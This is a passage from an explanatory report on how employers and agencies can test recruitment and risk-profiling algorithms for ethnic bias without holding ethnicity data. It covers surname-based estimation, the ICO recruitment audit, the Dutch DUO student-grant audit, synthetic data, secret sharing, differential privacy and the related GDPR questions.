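| Synthetic data | The firm's file and an outside dataset | Invented people with every attribute | Whoever compiled the outside dataset |
| Secret sharing | Applicants' answers, each split in two | Selection rates for each group | A third party, briefly |
| Differential privacy | True totals | Totals with random noise | Whoever calculates the totals |

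### Estimating ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods

American lenders and researchers who lack ethnicity data often estimate it from a person's surname and address, a method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to group B, and then uses Bayes' rule to adjust that share for where the applicant lives:

chance of B = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − s) × a)

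Here s is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to B, and b and a are the shares of all B people and all A people who live in her neighbourhood. Suppose s is 0.7, b is 0.02 and a is 0.01. The estimated probability that she belongs to B then rises from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01), or about 0.82. If b were 0.01 and a were 0.04, it would fall to about 0.37.

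The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. If B families with the most distinctive surnames cluster in a few neighbourhoods, the method counts the same evidence twice and its estimates become overconfident. It also works badly for groups that share surnames with others. Many Filipino families have Spanish surnames, for instance, so a test in Los Angeles would tend to count them as Hispanic.

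Suppose the firm labels each applicant with the more likely group, and the label is right for 80 per cent of each group. The 1,000 people labelled A are then 800 A applicants, of whom the tool selects 400, and 200 B applicants, of whom it selects 80, a rate of 48 per cent. The 1,000 people labelled B are 800 B applicants, of whom it selects 320, and 200 A applicants, of whom it selects 100, a rate of 42 per cent. The measured ratio is 0.875, although the true ratio is 0.80.

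With two groups of equal size, errors of this kind multiply the measured gap by 2 × accuracy − 1. If 80 per cent of labels are right, the measured gap is 60 per cent of the true one, and if only 50 per cent are right, it disappears. At 80 per cent accuracy and a true rate of 50 per cent for A, the true ratio has to fall below about 0.69 before the measured ratio drops below 0.80. The distortion is greater when one group is much smaller. If the firm had 1,800 A applicants and 200 B applicants, most people labelled B would belong to A, and a true ratio of 0.80 would be measured as 0.94.

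The firm can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap of six points by 0.6, but only if it knows how accurate its labels are. If it believed they were 90 per cent accurate, it would calculate a gap of 7.5 points and a ratio of 0.85. To measure their accuracy for its own applicants, it needs to know the real ethnicity of at least some of those applicants.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. This happens when whatever causes the wrong label also affects the score. Suppose the tool marks down certain postcodes, and the firm's labels depend heavily on postcode too. A applicants who live in those areas get a B label and a low score, while B applicants who live elsewhere get an A label and a high score. The labels are still 80 per cent right:

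| Label | A applicants | B applicants | Measured selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800, of whom 440 selected | 200, of whom 120 selected | 56% |
| B | 200, of whom 60 selected | 800, of whom 280 selected | 34% |

The measured ratio is now 0.61. To judge whether its result is too high or too low, the firm therefore has to know which people the method mislabels and how the tool treats them, as well as how accurate the labels are.

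The firm could avoid fixed labels and count an applicant with an estimate of 0.82 as 0.82 of a B applicant and 0.18 of an A applicant. This gives the correct selection rates, apart from chance, if the estimates are sound and the tool selects both groups equally often among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If the tool selects B applicants less often than A applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, perhaps because it undervalues foreign diplomas, the weighted count understates the gap.

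Testing for bias without holding the sensitive attribute does not exempt a firm from either law. Under the GDPR, an estimate of that attribute for an identifiable applicant is special-category data, and under the CCPA it is probably sensitive personal information.

### What the British regulator found in recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools that had agreed to take part. Many of them tested for bias by comparing selection rates between groups, often with four fifths as the minimum ratio. Several predicted candidates' gender or ethnicity, usually from their names, instead of asking for it (ICO, *AI tools in recruitment*, 2024).

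The auditors found that some providers had not treated the predictions as special-category data, although an intentional inference counts as such. Candidates often did not know about the predictions and could not access them. Providers could estimate only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". They generally could not show that the estimates were reliable enough to reveal bias, and very few had properly assessed the risk that a test would miss it.

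The ICO concluded that inferred data "will not be adequate and accurate enough" for monitoring bias and will therefore not comply with data protection law. When it announced the findings, the ICO (2024) said it had instructed these providers to collect accurate information directly from candidates.

The conclusion is a little too strong as a general rule, because a firm with many applicants and a verified sample could measure its error rate, correct for it and detect a large gap. But the providers in the audits had not done so, and the calculations above support the regulator's concern, since the true ratio can be 0.80 when the unverified ratio is 0.875. British law also makes the instruction easier to follow. It lets an employer record ethnicity for equality monitoring without consent, whereas the Amsterdam office needs an exception whether it asks applicants for their ethnicity or infers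 it.

The ICO praised a provider of game-based assessments that sent candidates an optional survey after the assessment and attached the answers to anonymous profiles. It also considered whether providers could use the ethnicity data that employers collect from new recruits. This data would be more accurate than guesses, but using it for bias testing would probably conflict with the purpose for which employers collected it. The data would also leave out rejected candidates, so providers could not calculate a selection rate from it alone.

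### The Dutch student-grant audit

The student-grant case that van Bekkum adapted as an example shows what an auditor can learn with and without ethnicity data. From 2012 to 2023, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile that gave students points for type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check, often with a home visit.

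In 2023 journalists reported that, according to lawyers, 367 of the 376 students (97.6 per cent) the lawyers had helped in such cases had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others whom DUO accused. DUO commissioned a study from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The study, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Prejudice"), went to parliament on 1 March 2024.

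#### The first test, without ethnicity data

DUO held no data on its students' origins. It had asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to add them to its records for this test alone, but the figures did not arrive in time. Algorithm Audit considered public statistics on each postcode area but rejected them as methodologically inadequate. The consultancy PwC did use postcode statistics in a parallel study for the education ministry, but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated equal cases equally.

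The foundation therefore tested what it could, comparing students' risk scores with how often staff selected them in each education, age and distance category. In 2014, students registered between one metre and one kilometre from their parents had a risk score 3.0 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 6.8 times the average. The profile already gave points for living nearby, and staff apparently counted this again because their work instructions told them to look for it.

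DUO could act on this finding without knowing anyone's origin, but it did not answer the question that had prompted the study. Algorithm Audit wrote that it could draw no conclusion about students with a migration background and recommended further research. DUO's director-general and the education minister nevertheless apologised for indirect discrimination on the day the report reached parliament. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the evidence at that point consisted of surnames and assessments.

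#### The second test, with totals from the statistics office

On 6 May 2024 Statistics Netherlands delivered its figures, which covered more than 300,000 students in five separate years. For 1,401 groups, such as students aged 19 or 20 in a given type of education, it supplied the number of students by country of birth and origin, but no records of individuals. It gave figures only for groups of more than ten people and rounded them to the nearest ten.

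Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European background, meaning those born outside Europe or with a parent born there, with students of Dutch origin:

| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high risk score, relative to students of Dutch origin | 2.0 times | 0.9 times |
| Chance of selection for a check, relative to students of Dutch origin | 6.2 times | 3.6 times |
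| Share of all selected students | 63.2% | 69.1% |

In 2014 these students made up 22 per cent of the 248,650 who received the higher grant. DUO selected about 3.2 per cent of them for a check, against about 0.5 per cent of students of Dutch origin. They were also three times as likely to receive a home visit that found nothing wrong. According to the university magazine Ad Valvas, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that the bias seemed even more pronounced than the government had thought.

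The totals also showed that the manual step had widened the gap that the profile created. Among students with a high risk score in 2014, those of non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and mentioned the work instructions as a possible cause.

Education and distance acted as proxies for non-European background. In 2014, 63 per cent of students in the lowest levels of vocational education had such a background, compared with 13 per cent at universities. Age had the opposite effect, because the profile gave more points to younger students and students with a non-European background tended to be older. Identifying these effects required information beyond the profile itself.

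The figure of 0.9 for 2019 does not show that the profile had become fair. DUO put students into a separate "unknown" risk category if it did not know where their parents lived, as with many students born outside Europe, such as refugees. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still over-represented in the highest risk categories. An auditor who had asked for only two groups would have missed this.

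Country of birth is only a stand-in for ethnicity, and Statistics Netherlands does not track grandchildren of migrants, so the test counted them as Dutch. The office also rounds its figures, which can distort rates much more for small groups than for large ones. If DUO had selected 14 of 54 students, the published figures would be 10 of 50, and the rate would appear to be 20 per cent instead of 26.

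Auditors who receive only totals also cannot run new analyses on the data. Algorithm Audit could not separate vocational students from the rest in its 2019 analysis of risk scores, because the tables did not contain that combination. It also could not determine whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often, because the checks had concentrated on them and DUO's random samples were too small.

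The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later found that DUO had based its criteria on experience and common sense, without an objective justification. The regulator said DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to the legal news service DataGuidance.

#### Clustering, and what a private firm could copy

The same audit also used a clustering tool that needs no data on origin. The tool groups people by their ordinary characteristics and searches for the group with the worst outcomes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the cluster with the highest bias contained relatively many students in vocational education, students who lived near their parents, and students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. According to the paper, this matched the groups that the totals had shown to be at a disadvantage.

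For the hiring firm, clustering is a sensible first step. In Amsterdam it requires a lawful basis, but no Article 9 exception if the inputs contain nothing sensitive. In Los Angeles the right to limit does not apply to such inputs. The firm might find that the tool treats applicants without a driving licence worst. It could then ask whether the job requires one, but it would not know whether this mainly affects group B. In the Dutch case, that information came from the totals.

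Totals for large enough groups do not identify anyone, so DUO could use them without holding any student's origin. Statistics Netherlands did handle data on students' origins, and it needs its own legal grounds to do so. DUO also had to supply records about its students, which counts as processing personal data. Article 4a would probably not have helped DUO even if it had existed, because the risk profile was a simple set of rules, not an AI system.

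A private employer may find the Dutch method hard to copy. DUO is a government agency whose case had reached parliament, and it still waited months for the figures. The minimum group size would also hide much of the detail for an employer with 2,000 applicants. Splitting them by five categories of origin and ten vacancies would leave an average of 40 people per group, and many groups of selected applicants would fall below the minimum.

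### Combining two datasets into synthetic applicants

If no statistics office will match the records, the firm can try to combine its own file with a separate dataset that includes ethnicity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, describe a bank that knows its customers' savings, occupations and loan outcomes but not their race. A census table gives the racial mix of each occupation. The method links the two datasets through occupation, the only variable they share.

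The simplest version of the method draws an occupation, then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's customers in that occupation, and finally draws a race from the census figures for that occupation. Repeating this produces a set of invented customers with every attribute. The bank runs its model on them and compares the results by race. Two other versions use the same data, but one keeps the proportions in the bank's file exactly, and the other assumes that a hidden variable explains how all the others are related.

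The hiring firm could use driving licences to link its own file to a survey. Suppose the survey finds that 60 per cent of A people and 40 per cent of B people hold one, as in the first licence example. The firm's file shows that the tool selects 700 of 1,000 licence holders and 200 of 1,000 others. The invented applicants reproduce the correct ratio of selection rates, 0.80.

Now suppose that the tool also marks down a language school that only B applicants attended. It selects 480 of the 600 A licence holders but only 220 of the 400 B licence holders, and treats people without a licence as before. The true ratio is now 340 to 560, or 0.61. The synthetic data still give 0.80, because the firm's file shows the same total of 700 selected licence holders out of 1,000. The method captures only the part of the gap explained by the shared variable, because it assumes that people with the same value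 are alike in every other relevant respect.

Ramineni and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that researchers often use for work on fairness. They set aside 30 per cent of each as real test data and split the columns of the rest into two files that shared one variable. Using the three versions and two choices of shared variable for each dataset, they built 18 synthetic datasets. They then tested a simple classifier on the real and synthetic data and compared the selection ratios:

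| Dataset | Attribute | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (5,278 US criminal defendants) | Race | 0.000 to 0.057 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.016 to 0.079 |
| Adult (45,222 people, US census data) | Race | 0.063 to 0.144 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.002 to 0.162 |
| German Credit (1,000 borrowers) | Age | 0.170 to 0.218 |
| German Credit | Sex | 0.015 to 0.068 |

An error of 0.05 would be tolerable for a first check, but an error of 0.14 could make a true ratio of 0.80 look like 0.94. For age in the German data, the method did about as well as a baseline that treated all variables as unrelated and had an error of 0.195. The firm would not know in advance which of these cases its data resembled.

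The experiments probably also understate the errors a firm would see in practice, because both files came from the same people. A real census describes the whole population, while the firm's file describes only those who applied. The researchers acknowledge that they only simulated separate sources, and suggest that future work could calculate every result compatible with the two files. This would give the firm a range instead of a single, possibly wrong figure.

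Testing with invented applicants is legally one of the more promising methods. The firm needs a lawful basis for using its own file, but it does not need to learn any real applicant's ethnicity. The invented applicants should not be copies of real ones. If the firm draws complete rows from its file and adds an ethnicity to each, it could attach a guess to a row that is recognisably one person's, which would bring back the problem of inferred data. In California the firm also has to meet the conditions for deidentified information.

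### Splitting each answer between two parties

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In Boston, the Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps by sex and race without seeing individual employers' data. For the hiring firm, the simplest form is secret sharing, which splits each applicant's answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer by itself.

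In this example, group A is coded 0 and group B is coded 1, and all results keep only their last three digits, so 1,001 becomes 1. For each applicant, a computer picks a random number from 0 to 999. It adds that number to the applicant's code to make the employer's share, and subtracts the same number from 1,000 to make the third party's share.

| Applicant | Code | Random number | Employer's share | Third party's share |
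|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 638 | 639 | 362 |
| 2 | 0 | 271 | 271 | 729 |
| 3 | 1 | 905 | 906 | 95 |

The employer cannot tell from 639 whether applicant 1 belongs to A or B, because that number was equally likely in either case. The employer adds up its shares and gets 816 (1,816 without the thousand), and the third party gets 186. These sum to 1,002, or 2 without the thousand, so two of the three applicants belong to B. If the tool selected applicants 1 and 2, the parties add only those two applicants' shares and get 910 and 91. These sum to 1,001, or 1, so the tool selected one of the two B applicants.

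A real system needs more steps because there are more than two groups and some applicants do not answer. The protocol that He and colleagues designed performs a hidden comparison for each applicant, which yields 1 if the combined value matches the group in question and 0 if not. Multiplying two such results shows whether an applicant belongs to both groups, so the parties can also calculate the selection rate for women from group B. Neither party sees the intermediate values.

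In a check on synthetic data, the protocol's results differed from an ordinary calculation by about one part in a billion on average. The protocol does not correct wrong answers or make up for missing ones, so it leaves in place the distortions that arise when applicants decide whether to consent.

In an industrial trial, He and colleagues ran the system on InfoJobs with data from January to June 2024. It processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for daily monitoring. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. Most of the work was joining data sources and designing the dashboard, not the cryptography.

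The trial used only gender and three age bands (under 27, 27 to 37, and over 37), neither of which is special-category data. It shows that the calculation works at scale, and it should take no longer for ethnicity because the method treats all attributes alike. The company simulated the third party, so the trial does not show that an independent organisation would run its half of the calculation reliably.

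The design also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and do not collude. If the employer and the third party combine their halves, they can recover every answer. Choosing a third party with its own reputation to protect, such as a research centre, makes collusion less likely but not impossible.

Even honest parties can learn an applicant's group from the published totals. Suppose the dashboard shows on Monday that the tool has selected 400 of 1,000 B applicants, and on Tuesday 400 of 1,001. If only one person applied in between, the employer knows that she belongs to B. This risk is realistic, because the InfoJobs dashboard updates daily and shows results for individual job offers, which received 211 applications each on average. The employer could publish less often and suppress small groups, as Statistics Netherlands did.

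### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy deals with the same leak by adding random noise to each published total, so that including or excluding one person hardly changes what anyone can learn. A parameter called epsilon sets the strength of the protection. With an epsilon of 0.1, one applicant can change the probability of any published result by at most about 10 per cent, and the usual noise for a count is about ten people on average. If the tool selected 400 of 1,000 B applicants, an error of ten would move the rate by one percentage point, enough to change a ratio of 0.80 to 0.78 or 0.82. If it selected 16 of 40, the same error would give a rate of 15 or 65 per cent instead of 40. An epsilon of 1 would reduce the average error to one person but weaken the protection. He et al. preferred secret sharing partly because hiring data often contain small groups. Noise also protects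 only the published result, so whoever calculates the true total still needs the labels and a legal ground for holding them.

### Are secret shares still personal data?

Privacy law clearly applies to the fairness test when the answers are collected, because the third party sees each applicant's actual answer before splitting it and deleting the original. This step requires the applicant's consent.

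After the deletion, the employer holds a random number next to a code that it can link to a named applicant, so the record as a whole is personal data for the employer. It is harder to say whether the number is *special-category* data. Article 9 covers data that reveal ethnicity, and the employer cannot learn the applicant's ethnicity from 639 without the other half, however much computing power it has.

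The answer may depend on how easily the employer could get the other half. In C-582/14 (2016), the Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of obtaining the visitor's identity from the internet provider. An employer has no such means if its contract forbids it to obtain the third party's half and its partner would refuse to hand it over. In C-413/23 P, on pseudonymised data, the Court also considered what each recipient can realistically find out, which supports the same conclusion.

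The opposing argument is that the calculation processes sensitive data, because the two parties combine their halves inside the protected computation to use each applicant's ethnicity. If they jointly decide the purpose and method, they may be joint controllers, and an authority could reasonably look at what they do together rather than at what each stores. The GDPR defines processing broadly enough to include a calculation whose inputs nobody can read. For the calculation, this seems the stronger argument, so the firm should assume that it needs an Article 9 exception and treat secret sharing as a way of meeting its security duties.

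The ICO, the British regulator, is similarly cautious about related techniques and has reminded recruitment providers that pseudonymised and de-identified information remains subject to data protection law unless they have effectively anonymised it. In California, the employer should not assume that its shares count as deidentified, because they would remain linked to its applicants. The third party would need a contract as a service provider or contractor, like any other outside auditor.

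With secret sharing, a thief who copied the employer's database would get random numbers in place of people's ethnicity. The GDPR normally requires an organisation to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, but not if it had made the stolen data unintelligible to outsiders.
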